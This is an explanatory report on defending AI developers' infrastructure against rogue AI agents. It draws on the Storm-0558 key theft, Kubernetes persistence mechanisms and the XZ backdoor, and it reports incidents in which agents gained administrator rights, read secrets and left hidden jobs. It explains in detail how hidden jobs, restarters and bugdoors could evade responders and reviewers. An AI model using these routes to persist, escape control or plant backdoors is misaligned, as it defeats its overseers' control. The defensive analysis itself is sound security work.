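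Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. Staff replaced the keys for its consumer identity system by hand, and did so infrequently. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them. It had already automated replacement for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no alert to warn staff about old keys. The 2016 key therefore still worked more than two years after its planned retirement.

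The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys through one shared service without properly updating the software libraries that checked tokens so that they could distinguish between the two. As a result, business mail systems accepted the consumer key. Having separate keys for separate systems only helps if every service that checks a token enforces the separation.

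The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. One of its analysts followed up alerts from a custom rule that used a mailbox log Microsoft offered only with a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen credentials or compromised devices, and discovered the forged tokens ten days after the department's report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice suggested that the intruder was stealing tokens from them. A forged token looks much like a stolen one to the service that receives it, so the responders were looking for a theft from the victims that hadn't happened.

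In late June, Microsoft invalidated the key and cleared the cached data that let other systems keep accepting tokens signed with it. The group turned to phishing almost immediately, which is good evidence that it had lost its access. Invalidating the key also made the intruder easier to track, because Microsoft's own systems had stopped using the key and any new signature had to come from the intruder.

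Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but never established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published in September 2023, named a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, as the most probable source. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024. It also suspects, without direct evidence, that the theft is connected to the same group's break-in to its corporate network between April and August 2021. If so, the group had a working key for about two years before its first known use.

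The Cyber Safety Review Board considered the unknown route worse than the loss of the key, because Microsoft could not tell whether it had closed the gap. The Board also left open the possibility that the group had taken other keys. An AI developer therefore can't infer from a successful key replacement that the intruder is locked out. The old key stops working, but an intruder who can still reach the place where the company keeps its keys can take the new one.

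### Declared accounts and second approvals

An identity team can keep extra accounts from lasting by listing every permitted account in a file and requiring a second person to review any change to it. Every few minutes, a program compares the live accounts with the file and deletes any that aren't listed. Microsoft similarly advises its customers to set up cloud environments from secure defaults and watch for "drift", or departures from the approved settings.

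Such a program could have removed the agents' two June administrator accounts at OpenAI within minutes rather than days. It would have to run outside Artifactory, with credentials that an Artifactory administrator could not change, since the agents could otherwise have switched it off. The main drawback is that an engineer who is locked out during an emergency can't create a new account, so the company needs a sealed emergency login and has to guard it.

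Requiring two people to approve a new administrator protects against one compromised or careless employee. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a similar rule for staff who handle valuable or long-lived keys manually. At an AI company, the approvers have to be people, because two instances of the same model may approve each other's requests, which is little better than one approval. The rule also covers only the official route to administrator rights. OpenAI's agents went through flaws in the software, so nobody was asked for approval.

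### Credentials tied to a job and machine

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A bound token works only with a second secret, typically a private key that stays on one machine. The token identifies the matching public key, and the service requires the sender to prove that it holds the private one. An intruder who copies the token to a server outside the company can't provide that proof.

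Engineers can go further and give each workload, such as a single training job, an identity based on where it runs and who launched it. The platform confirms that identity when the job starts, so engineers don't have to store a password in the job's configuration. If OpenAI had done this for Artifactory, each run would have had its own identity instead of sharing one credential. Responders could then have linked actions to particular runs and cut off one run without disturbing the others.

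Amazon's cloud service avoids reusable tokens for such requests. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, its software derives a narrow signing key from the customer's credential and signs each request separately, so a captured signature can authorise only that same action. Schemes like this require changing both the software that sends requests and every service that checks them, which is difficult when the software is old or was bought from another company.

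Binding protects less against a stolen signing key, because an intruder who can forge a token can name its own public key in it and then prove that it holds the matching private key. To prevent this, the service must also check that the machine's key appears in a separate register of approved machines. Binding also doesn't help while the intruder is still running on the machine the token is bound to, because it can use the private key there.

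### Automatic replacement and records of issued tokens

Microsoft's outage shows why companies put off replacing keys. If a service hasn't received the new public key when the identity service switches keys, that service's users can't log in. Automatic systems avoid this by publishing the new key early and accepting both keys for a while. Not all identity software can do this. In January 2026, Łaskawiec's *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* compared the NIST draft with Keycloak, a widely used identity server, and found that automatic replacement of signing keys was still listed as future work for Keycloak.

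A record of every issued token is a stronger defence against forgery. The identity service gives each token a unique number and records that number in a database, which other services check before granting access. A forged token fails even if its signature is valid, because the database has no entry for it. Google rebuilt its identity system to use this approach where it could, after a 2009 break-in by a group it has since linked to Storm-0558.

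This method requires a database lookup for every check, so the database has to be fast and almost always available. The Cyber Safety Review Board also notes that the method doesn't work for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. An AI developer owns most of the services its agents use, so this limitation matters less inside its research systems. Thousands of running jobs could still put a heavy load on the database. An intruder who can write to the database can also add an entry for its forged token.

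Keys that work in fewer places limit the damage from a theft that nobody detects. A developer could use separate signing keys for evaluations, training and customer products, and make each service accept only its own key. An agent that stole the evaluation key could then forge identities only within the evaluation environment.

### Keys held in hardware

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a signing key. Software can send the device a statement and receive a signature, but can't read the key. With such a device, agents could not have left a usable key file in a cache for other agents to find. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require these devices for the most sensitive US government systems. For moderately sensitive ones, they would also allow security chips built into servers, or confidential computing, which uses processor features to isolate and encrypt a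 program's memory. Confidential computing can be faster or cheaper than a dedicated device, but gives an intruder more to attack.

Moving to such hardware takes time. According to *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had put the signing keys for its consumer and business logins into hardware modules that replace the keys automatically. It later moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines. By its November 2025 progress report, more than two years after the intrusion, Microsoft had done the same for about 95% of the machines that sign business logins. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional hardware modules may not be practical at every scale.

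Keeping a signing key in a hardware module also leaves the signing function exposed. An intruder who controls the program that normally sends requests to the module can send their own. The module cannot identify who is behind a request, so if it signs whatever it receives, the intruder can obtain an administrator token that lasts ten years. In June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory's token renewal to get an administrator token. A hardware module would have signed that token too, because the request came from the legitimate software.

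The list of public keys that services trust also needs protection. An intruder that can add its own key to that list doesn't need the company's signing key, and replacing the company's key won't remove the intruder's. Responders have to compare the whole list with a known-good source.

A separate signing service can narrow the gap by refusing to sign any token that lasts longer than an hour, or that grants administrator rights without a second approval. It can also log every signature somewhere the requesting program can't alter. An intruder controlling that program could still obtain ordinary one-hour tokens, but the last of them would expire within an hour of responders cutting off the intruder's access to the device.

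## How can a stopped job or a hidden copy come back?

An intruder can return even after every stolen key has been replaced if a system is still configured to run the intruder's program. On a training cluster, that system is most likely the orchestrator, because engineers install it to restart stopped jobs.

### The control loop

Kubernetes relies on many small programs called controllers. For as long as the cluster operates, each controller repeatedly reads the desired state, compares it with what is actually running, and makes or requests changes to remove any difference. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the set temperature.

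Suppose an intruder has stored a job whose description specifies one running copy of a program, and a responder finds and kills the process. The job controller now counts zero running copies instead of one, so it requests a replacement. Another component picks a machine, possibly a different one, and the kubelet (the program that manages containers on each machine) starts the container. The same thing would happen after a memory fault or a power cut, because the controller acts only on the difference between the specified and running counts, which is the same whether the process crashed or was killed deliberately.

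According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the orchestrator retries a failing job up to six times by default. It waits 10 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, up to a maximum of six minutes. The six waits add up to ten and a half minutes, so a responder who kept killing the replacements would eventually stop the job. But the retry limit is set in the job's description, so an intruder who writes the description can choose a much higher one. Kubernetes has no retry limit for services that are meant to run indefinitely.

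Taking a compromised machine offline can help the intruder. When a machine becomes unavailable, Kubernetes moves its work to other machines and can reattach the same storage there. If responders unplug the machine but leave the job's description in place, Kubernetes may start the intruder's program on a clean machine, with access to the same files.

Responders therefore have to remove the description, which may itself have been created by another description. A schedule can create a job, which creates a pod, which runs the program in a container. Many companies also use a deployment tool that copies configurations from the source repository into the cluster and will restore a schedule that someone deletes by hand.

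| What responders stop | What starts it again | What they have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| A container | The kubelet on that machine | The pod |
| A pod | The controller for jobs | The job's description |
| A job that runs on a schedule | The controller for schedules | The schedule |
| A schedule | The deployment tool | The entry in the source repository |

Deleting a job's description can also leave its process running. Kubernetes' standard command-line tool deletes a job's pods along with the job, but some other ways of deleting a job leave its pods running until they finish or fail, according to the Kubernetes documentation. A responder who deletes the description with a custom script should therefore check that the process has stopped.

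Suspending a job during an investigation is often better than deleting it, because this stops the pods but keeps the job's description as evidence. However, someone could later resume the job without knowing why it was suspended.

### Schedules, start-up files and mutual restarters

A scheduled task can restore a deleted file without an orchestrator. Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromise in which an intruder had taken over a customer's account on a Linux web-hosting service. The intruder didn't control the underlying server, but used the account's ordinary management panel to register a scheduled task. The task wrote a malicious file into the website's folders at regular intervals, so if someone deleted the file, the next run recreated it. The task also set restrictive permissions on the file, which made it harder to change or remove by hand.

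Microsoft calls this mechanism "self-healing", which is also the Kubernetes term for its recovery features. The intruder could keep its access even after the victim had closed the original way in. The file also did nothing until the intruder sent it a particular signal, so someone watching the website's normal traffic would have had little reason to suspect it. Microsoft recommends regular reviews of scheduled tasks, which would have revealed the task that kept restoring the file. A training cluster differs greatly from a rented web account, but in both cases responders have to remove the task before the file, or at least before the task next runs.

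According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, suspending a schedule in a cluster doesn't affect jobs it has already started, so responders have to stop those separately. When someone lifts the suspension, runs missed in the meantime may start immediately. By default, the cluster keeps records of only the last three successful jobs and the last failed job from each schedule. If an intruder's job runs successfully every hour, these records cover about three hours, and responders need logs stored elsewhere to see what it did before then.

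A start-up file works similarly, but an event such as a restart or a login triggers it. Rebooting a machine removes a program that exists only in memory, but it also runs anything the intruder has added to the start-up files. A machine that loads a clean system image each time it boots avoids this problem, unless it then reads start-up settings from shared storage. Storage like the home directories on Meta's clusters, which outlived every job, could bring a foothold back.

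Kubernetes also has a local version of the desired state, which responders can easily overlook. The kubelet can start pods from description files on its own machine without any instruction from the control plane. Kubernetes' *Create static Pods* shows that such a pod keeps running after someone deletes it from the central list. When someone stops its container on the machine itself, a replacement is running 20 seconds later. The pod stops for good only when someone removes the file. Renaming the file may not be enough, because a copy left in the same folder can still take effect. Administrators can also configure the kubelet to fetch these descriptions regularly from a web address, so responders have to check the kubelet's settings as well as the folder.

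Mutual restarters are two programs that each check whether the other is running and start it again if it isn't. If they check every ten seconds, responders have to stop both within ten seconds. This is still one of the weaker arrangements, because a company that owns the machines can shut them all down at once. If both programs exist only in memory, a simultaneous shutdown removes them permanently. To survive it, at least one program needs a stored copy and something to launch it, so responders also have to check schedules, start-up files and the desired state.

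When responders clean machines one at a time, a copy on a machine they haven't reached can reinstall the program on machines they have already cleaned. Responders therefore need to block new writes and launches across the whole affected area before they start cleaning.

### Small scripts and full copies

Smaller copies are easier for an intruder to hide. A script that runs an agent might take up 10 kilobytes, so 100,000 copies would fit in a gigabyte. Searching for one by hand could be hopeless in a place like OpenAI's registry cache, which holds 20 million files and folders.

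A copy of a frontier model is much larger. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each one in a single byte:

10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes = 1 TB

Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them have 1,128 GB. The weights would fill about 89% of this, leaving 128 GB for working memory, which grows as the model handles more or longer tasks. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need 15 accelerators. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter would reduce the number to four, usually with some loss of quality.

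A running copy of this size leaves traces in several places, though some are fainter than one might expect:

- **Storage.** A terabyte is conspicuous on a laptop but not on a training cluster, where jobs regularly write checkpoints of that size or larger. A copy that is stored but not running leaves no other trace.
- **Transfer.** Moving 1 TB takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold weights to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than nine days.
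- **Accelerator time.** Eight accelerators running all day use 192 accelerator-hours. Someone else may notice that they are unavailable.
- **Power.** Eight H200s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, which is obvious on the meter for one rack but amounts to about one part in 18,000 of a 100-megawatt datacentre.

None of this helps against a small script that sends its requests to the developer's own model service, which runs the model on machines that the company already expects to be busy. For an agent trying to keep operating unseen, using such a script seems much easier than running a full copy, unless the agent is trying to escape monitoring on the service itself.

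Even a full copy can be easy to miss if it is part of normal operations, like the low-traffic checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked until 29 July.

### Refusing jobs that nobody approved

The control loop that recreates approved jobs when they stop can also delete an intruder's jobs. To do this, a company keeps a list of approved jobs, much like the list of permitted accounts, and stores it outside the cluster. A separate service signs each entry after review, and a controller that only this service can change automatically deletes any job that isn't on the list.

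Deleting a job after it starts still gives it some time to run. The company can avoid this with admission rules, which apply before the orchestrator stores a new object. Kubernetes first checks who sent a request and whether the sender is allowed to make it. An admission controller then examines the request and can reject it. A suitable rule would require a valid signature over the job's whole description, including the exact container image, a unique job number and an expiry time. Without the job number and expiry time, an intruder could resubmit a job that someone approved months ago.

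Admission rules can also keep a stopped job from coming back. The job controller has to request each replacement pod from the control plane, so an admission rule can check that request too. If the company has withdrawn the job's approval, the rule rejects the request, and the controller keeps retrying without success.

People can't read every job description, because a research company may run thousands of jobs a day, many launched by agents. They could instead approve templates. Agents could then change the learning rate or the mix of training data on their own, but a person would have to approve a new image, extra privileges or wider network access. Templates limit what a job can reach and how long it lasts, but they don't determine what it does. If an approved template lets an agent run code it has written, the agent can run a foothold's code there too. Someone who gets a harmful change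 through review can also put it on the approved list.

Another weakness of ordinary admission rules is that they are objects in the cluster they protect. According to Kubernetes (2026), anyone with sufficient privileges can delete them, and they provide no protection until someone creates them. The agents that became administrators of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July could probably have removed such rules before creating their pods.

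Kubernetes version 1.36 introduced a way to load the rules from files on disk before the control plane accepts any requests. The design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, specifies that nobody can bypass or change these rules through the normal interface, and that they can protect the ordinary rules from deletion. An intruder would need access to the control plane's disks to alter the files. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists the feature as alpha and off by default in version 1.36. A company that rents its control plane from a cloud provider may depend on the provider to offer it.

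The kubelet can start pods from files in a local folder, and these pods don't go through central admission. The company therefore has to turn this feature off where it doesn't need it, or make the folder and the kubelet's settings part of a system image that jobs can't write to.

### Jobs that expire

An expiry time can stop a job that responders haven't found. Kubernetes has an optional deadline that limits a job's total running time, however many replacement pods it uses. But the deadline is set in the job's description, so an intruder who writes the description can leave it out. The timer also restarts from zero if someone suspends and resumes the job.

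A stronger version puts the decision outside the cluster. A renewing authority, a small service that no agent can change, issues each approved job a signed permit with an expiry time. The machine running the job checks the permit and stops the job when the permit expires. An intruder with full control of the machine can disable that check, so storage and identity services check the permit too. The intruder could still keep its program running, but once the permit expired, the program would lose access to data and the model service.

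Suppose permits last 24 hours and the authority renews them every 12. An agent has used approved templates to launch 12 jobs, each able to relaunch the others. At 15:00 on Monday, responders discover one of the jobs. They don't know how many more there are, so they tell the authority to renew permits only for jobs that a human owner reconfirms.

Every permit was renewed within the previous 12 hours, so each has between 12 and 24 hours left. Responders kill the one job they know about. The other 11 keep running until at least 03:00 on Tuesday, and about half are still running at 09:00 if their renewal times are evenly spread. By 15:00 all of them have stopped, even though responders never found them, and the same would be true of 12,000 jobs. No job can relaunch another, because a new job would need a new permit.

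A day is still a long time to leave an intruder running. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents had read 956 secrets less than three hours after the first alert. With one-hour permits and renewal every 30 minutes, all the jobs in the example would have stopped by 16:00 on Monday. Renewal would add little load, since 10,000 jobs renewing every half hour would send fewer than six requests a second. But shorter permits leave less time to repair the authority if it breaks down. Under the 24-hour scheme it can be offline for 12 hours before any approved job stops, but under the one-hour scheme only for 30 minutes. Long training runs can resume from a checkpoint, so they would lose only the work done since the last one.

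Expiry does little against an undiscovered job if the authority renews every permit automatically. The company can require a human owner to confirm each job at intervals, which gives

longest life without discovery = time between confirmations + permit length

With weekly confirmation and 24-hour permits, the limit is eight days, provided the owner reads the list of jobs before confirming it. An owner who has to confirm 200 jobs every Monday may well approve them all without reading.

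OpenAI's August report describes work on a related safeguard that would automatically terminate one of its evaluations if alerted staff don't respond within a short time. Both designs stop a run by default if people do nothing. OpenAI's version can react much faster than a daily permit, but only if a monitor detects the problem and raises an alert, while a permit expires without one.

### If the renewing authority is compromised

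An intruder who controls the authority can renew its own jobs for as long as it keeps control. Machines should therefore reject any permit that expires more than 24 hours from the current time, whoever signed it. They also need a clock that jobs can't change. With both in place, every hidden job's permit expires within 24 hours after responders disconnect the authority. Responders have 12 hours to bring a clean authority online before the permits of genuine jobs start to expire.

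If the intruder has copied the authority's signing key, disconnecting the service isn't enough. The company also has to withdraw the key, which stops the whole cluster unless a new authority has already issued replacement permits from a list of jobs that responders trust.

The intruder could also refuse to renew permits, which would stop all the company's work within a day. Staff need an emergency way to issue permits, and it needs as much protection as the authority.

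If renewals require signatures from two separately run authorities, an intruder has to compromise both to forge a renewal, but a saboteur can stop renewals by disabling either one. This is probably a good trade-off for most research jobs, because an interrupted experiment is annoying, whereas an intruder that can renew itself indefinitely defeats the purpose of expiry.

### Matching accelerators to approved jobs

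A company can check whether these controls work by comparing the accelerators in use with the jobs it has approved. Comparing only the totals is too imprecise to detect a small hidden copy. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators running at 85% of capacity, about the level at Meta, uses 204,000 accelerator-hours a day. The hidden copy on eight accelerators adds 192 hours, or less than 0.1%. A 1% error in the totals would be enough to hide ten such copies.

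Instead, the company has to check that each busy accelerator is listed under an approved job. Eight busy accelerators with no job would stand out immediately, however large the cluster. The activity measurements should not come only from software on the machine, since an intruder with full control there can falsify them. Power meters in the racks and traffic counters in the network switches provide separate evidence. The company should investigate a server that draws several extra kilowatts while its software reports it as idle.

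This method misses a copy that shares accelerators with an approved job, as in Redwood Research's example of an agent working on a computer that holds its own weights. The records would show an approved job on every device. The job might run more slowly than usual, but training speed varies for many ordinary reasons.

It also misses the script that calls the model service, so the company needs similar accounts for model requests. A script that sends one request every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day, which are easy to miss among the millions that a large developer's staff and agents might send. The service can refuse any request that doesn't carry the identity of an approved job. It can also limit how much each job uses the model. When a job's permit expires, its requests stop working too.

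A script could still use a stolen key for another company's model. Those requests would not appear in the developer's own accounts, so the developer would have to block them at the network boundary.

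## How can a backdoor enter infrastructure code unnoticed?

Most of the defences described so far rely on the company's own source code being sound. The lists of permitted accounts and approved jobs may well be files in a source repository too. A backdoor is hidden code or a deliberate weakness that lets someone in. If it is in the source, each rebuild reinstalls it.

A developer can return to an older copy of its code, but doing so is disruptive. Suppose a developer merges 5,000 changes a day into its main version and discovers that an agent has been planting backdoors for 30 days. The copy from before the breach doesn't contain them, but it lacks 150,000 later changes, most of them useful. Responders would have to review those changes again or give up a month of work.

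### Malicious lines, bugs, settings and dependencies

The crudest backdoor is an openly malicious change, such as a line of code that accepts a secret password. Most reviewers would recognise it if they read it, so it is likely to go unnoticed only if nobody reads it.

A backdoor is safer for the intruder if it can pass as an honest mistake, such as a missing check on the size of an input. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "bugdoor". A reviewer who spots one asks for a correction, and the author makes it without raising suspicion. An AI agent that writes hundreds of changes a week can hide bugdoors especially well, because it will also make genuine mistakes.

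A configuration change can widen permissions without altering any program. Editing one word may let an account write to a store that it could previously only read. Even experienced engineers can't always predict what a setting will do. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects with a combined total of more than 17,000 configuration options, and found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted but whose intended behavior wasn't documented. In one case, a setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate, but a second setting, meant only to delay that check, switched it off, and nobody noticed for more than two decades. This was an accident, but a deliberate change of the same kind would have looked the same.

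A dependency is outside code that a program relies on. When a company upgrades one, its repository may show only a new version number, while the build brings in thousands of lines that nobody at the company has read. In 2024 a backdoor in a dependency came close to giving an unknown group access to a large share of the world's Linux servers.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing data. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to an analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For years, Lasse Collin maintained it alone as an unpaid hobby.

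On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. In spring 2022 other accounts, probably sock puppets, pressured Collin by complaining about the slow pace of releases. Collin answered that Jia Tan would have a bigger role. By December, Jia Tan was merging changes alone.

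*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) studied 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages and found that Jia Tan shifted from mostly writing code in 2022 to mostly doing maintenance in 2023. The maintenance included work on the build system and automated tests, which gave Jia Tan control over tools that might have exposed a backdoor.

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service for fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to make them fail. In March 2023 Jia Tan became XZ's main contact there. An account named Hans Jansen then contributed a feature to XZ that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts, which the backdoor later needed. The feature was incompatible with OSS-Fuzz, so Jia Tan asked Google to disable it in the tests. A bot confirmed that the request came from a recognised XZ maintainer and labelled it ready to merge, and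 Google soon accepted it.

The backdoor arrived in two parts. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added test files containing most of it to the repository. They didn't stand out, because compression software needs damaged and oddly formed files for testing, and nobody can read such files as text. Jia Tan put the script that unpacked the backdoor only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that a project publishes with each version, and uploaded that archive by hand the next day.

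Release archives for this kind of software often differ slightly from the repository, because developers add build files to help the people who package it. Anyone who read the repository could see the test files but not the script, while distributions that built from the archive got the script as well.

The backdoor let the holder of one private key run commands on a server without logging in, through OpenSSH, the standard tool for remote access to Linux machines. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines. This change brought XZ's code into OpenSSH's server process.

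Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on some Debian test installations were using too much processing time. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the new library was installed and 0.807 seconds after. Freund, who is not a security researcher, at first suspected Debian's package rather than XZ. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after the first backdoored release, when the affected versions had reached few distributions apart from pre-release ones. If the delay had been five milliseconds instead of half a second, the backdoor might have reached stable releases and stayed there for years.

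Jia Tan needed more than two years to reach that position, but an AI agent working at an AI developer may have write access to equally sensitive code from its first task.

### Which defences would have caught it

Lins and colleagues reviewed many of the possible defences within weeks of the disclosure. The table gives the probable effect of those defences and a few others on this attack.

| Defence | Probable effect on the XZ backdoor |
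|---|---|
| Second approval before merging | Weak, because the reviewer would have seen unreadable test files and no script |
| Two of three parties sign each release | Strong if the second signer compared the archive with the repository |
| Building from the repository instead of the archive | Strong, because the hidden code would have stayed inactive |
| Test files generated by readable commands | Strong, because the bulk of the backdoor would have needed another hiding place |
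| Public log of every release | Weak, because the publisher was a genuine maintainer |
| Reproducible build from the archive | None, because every rebuild would have included the backdoor |
| Compression code in a separate, restricted process | Strong, because the library could not have altered OpenSSH |
| Legal proof of maintainers' identity | Uncertain, because intruders can steal an identity or bribe its owner |

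Building from the repository seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, but few projects did it. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on, and found that only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates automatically from the repository. Jia Tan would no doubt have adapted to a rule requiring such builds, but the script would then have had to be in the repository, where anyone following the project could read it.

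*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) discusses the signing rule, with the maintainer, someone from a distribution and a community auditor as possible signers. To publish the backdoor, Jia Tan would have had to steal a second key or persuade a second person to approve it. The rule fails if every signer is malicious, or if the second signer approves without looking, which an overworked volunteer might well do.

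Closed code isn't obviously safer. Participants at *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a meeting on software supply chains in government, observed that users can examine open-source code and the process that delivered it, but have to trust the vendor of proprietary software. According to Lins and colleagues, many of the experts who analysed XZ believe similar attacks are possible in closed code. An AI developer's internal tools also have no outside users who might notice a symptom such as a slow login.

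### How much can review catch?

XZ had too few people to read its code. A leading AI developer employs many engineers, but its models write most of its code, so it can have the same problem on a larger scale. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a critic's list of Anthropic's choices that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Leading a task is a bigger role than writing code for it, so the figure probably understates how much of the code Claude writes.

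If careful review takes 15 minutes per change, reviewing 5,000 changes a day takes 1,250 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, the company needs 250 full-time reviewers. It will be tempted to let its models do most of the reviewing too.

Models can also add to the human workload. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a project in which Anthropic's models search other people's software for vulnerabilities. By October 2026 the models had flagged more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, and people had checked about 6,000 of them. Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of the project's reports and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

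Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) provides better evidence on how many flaws an automated reviewer finds. It concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Many bugdoors would be logic bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave models the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs. Each model had three attempts per bug and succeeded if it produced an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently.

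Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it had only the code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. Model-assisted fuzzing found none without the rule and one with it. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rules, though memory may have helped, since recent models recognised many of the older bugs by description. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

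An intruder needs only one flaw to get through. If an agent plants five flaws and the reviewer has a 15 in 21 chance of catching each one independently, at least one survives about 81% of the time. With a 20 in 21 chance, as Mythos 5 had with the rules, that falls to about 22%. Both figures may be too low, because the bugs in the test were accidental, while an intruder can choose where to put a flaw and how to disguise it. A developer could get more relevant figures by planting harmless flaws in its own code and counting how many its human and automated reviewers catch.

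The reviewer also has to distinguish the intruder's flaw from ordinary bugs. Anthropic's test runs turned up 316 other bugs in older versions of the same programs, and Anthropic was still reporting 127 of them to maintainers. A company that finds a flaw should fix it whatever the author intended, but it can't investigate the author of every bug as a possible intruder.

### Approval, ownership and fixed rules

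A developer can require approval from someone independent of the author before any change enters the main version. A second instance of the model that wrote the change isn't independent. A different company's model is better, though it may miss some of the same problems, and the most sensitive changes need a person's approval. Approval should apply to the exact content reviewed, so that any later edit cancels it, and should cover everything that goes into the build. Lins and colleagues suggest keeping binary test files out of the repository where possible and storing the commands that generate them instead.

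People can't approve every change, so the company has to decide which files need human approval. The best candidates are the files that control permissions, builds, tests and dependencies. If these account for 2% of the 5,000 daily changes, reviewing them takes 25 hours a day, or five people. Agents could still rewrite a training script on their own, but they couldn't decide which tests it must pass or who has to approve it. The file that lists the required approvers needs the same protection, because an agent that could edit it could remove the other restrictions.

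These owners should not be the people or agents who write most of the code. By January 2024, Jia Tan was writing code for XZ, helping run its build system and tests, and controlling its website. With separate owners, Jia Tan would have needed someone else's approval at several points. But separate ownership also creates a small group whose approval everyone needs, and its members can come under pressure, as Collin did.

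The company can pin each dependency by recording its exact version and digest, so that a build stops if it receives a different file. Pinning by digest would also block a substitute container image like the one at OpenAI, because the machine would reject an image with the right name but a different digest. But a company that had upgraded to the backdoored XZ and pinned it would have reinstalled the backdoor with every build.

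Waiting before adopting new releases therefore helps, because someone else may find a problem first. Two months would have been long enough to avoid the XZ backdoor, but two weeks would not. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so they need a faster route with closer inspection. Lins and colleagues also mention Cargo Vet, a tool that checks a project's dependencies against audits by people the project trusts.

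Mythos 5's improvement from 11 bugs to 20 is a good argument for writing security rules down. Once a rule is written, the company can also test it automatically on every change. For example, a test can try to connect without a certificate and block the change if it succeeds, while a reviewer sees only the words in a settings file. Other tests might confirm that no agent can approve its own work, or that evaluation jobs can't reach the internet. Whoever writes a change must not be able to edit these tests. Testing a change means running its code, as happened with the unmerged pull request at Hugging Face, so the machines that run the tests need to be isolated and hold no useful credentials.

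Tests still cover only the cases that someone thought to try. A backdoor that opens for one secret key would pass millions of them.

### Small components and formal proofs

People can inspect privileged code more thoroughly if there is less of it. The renewing authority, which issues permits to approved jobs, might need only 2,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read it in ten hours, and several people could do so before each release. But privileged code tends to grow. According to TechRadar, Anthropic found 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH that someone could reach without logging in, although the feature was off by default. The next version put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in.

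Careful engineers also make mistakes in small, critical components. In the same work on logic bugs, Claude found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before it runs. The flaw could have let unverified firmware run.

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, rather than a sample of cases, to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or a model writes the proof, which applies to every input the specification covers, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A company that can't fully trust its own agents can still let them write both the program and the proof, because people need to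 trust only the specification, the checker and the assumptions behind them.

Until recently, formally verifying even a small program took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz and that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

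RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 library entry points would not fail under stated conditions. In the process, Claude found bugs that testing had missed for years, including one that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. The XZ backdoor was built into the library only for x86-64, a different processor family, so a proof about a RISC-V version could have been valid while the servers people used were compromised. A proof also covers only the property chosen for it, and a program proven never to crash can still accept a secret key. When fuzz tests become specifications, whoever maintains the tests influences what the proof covers, and Jia Tan maintained them for XZ.

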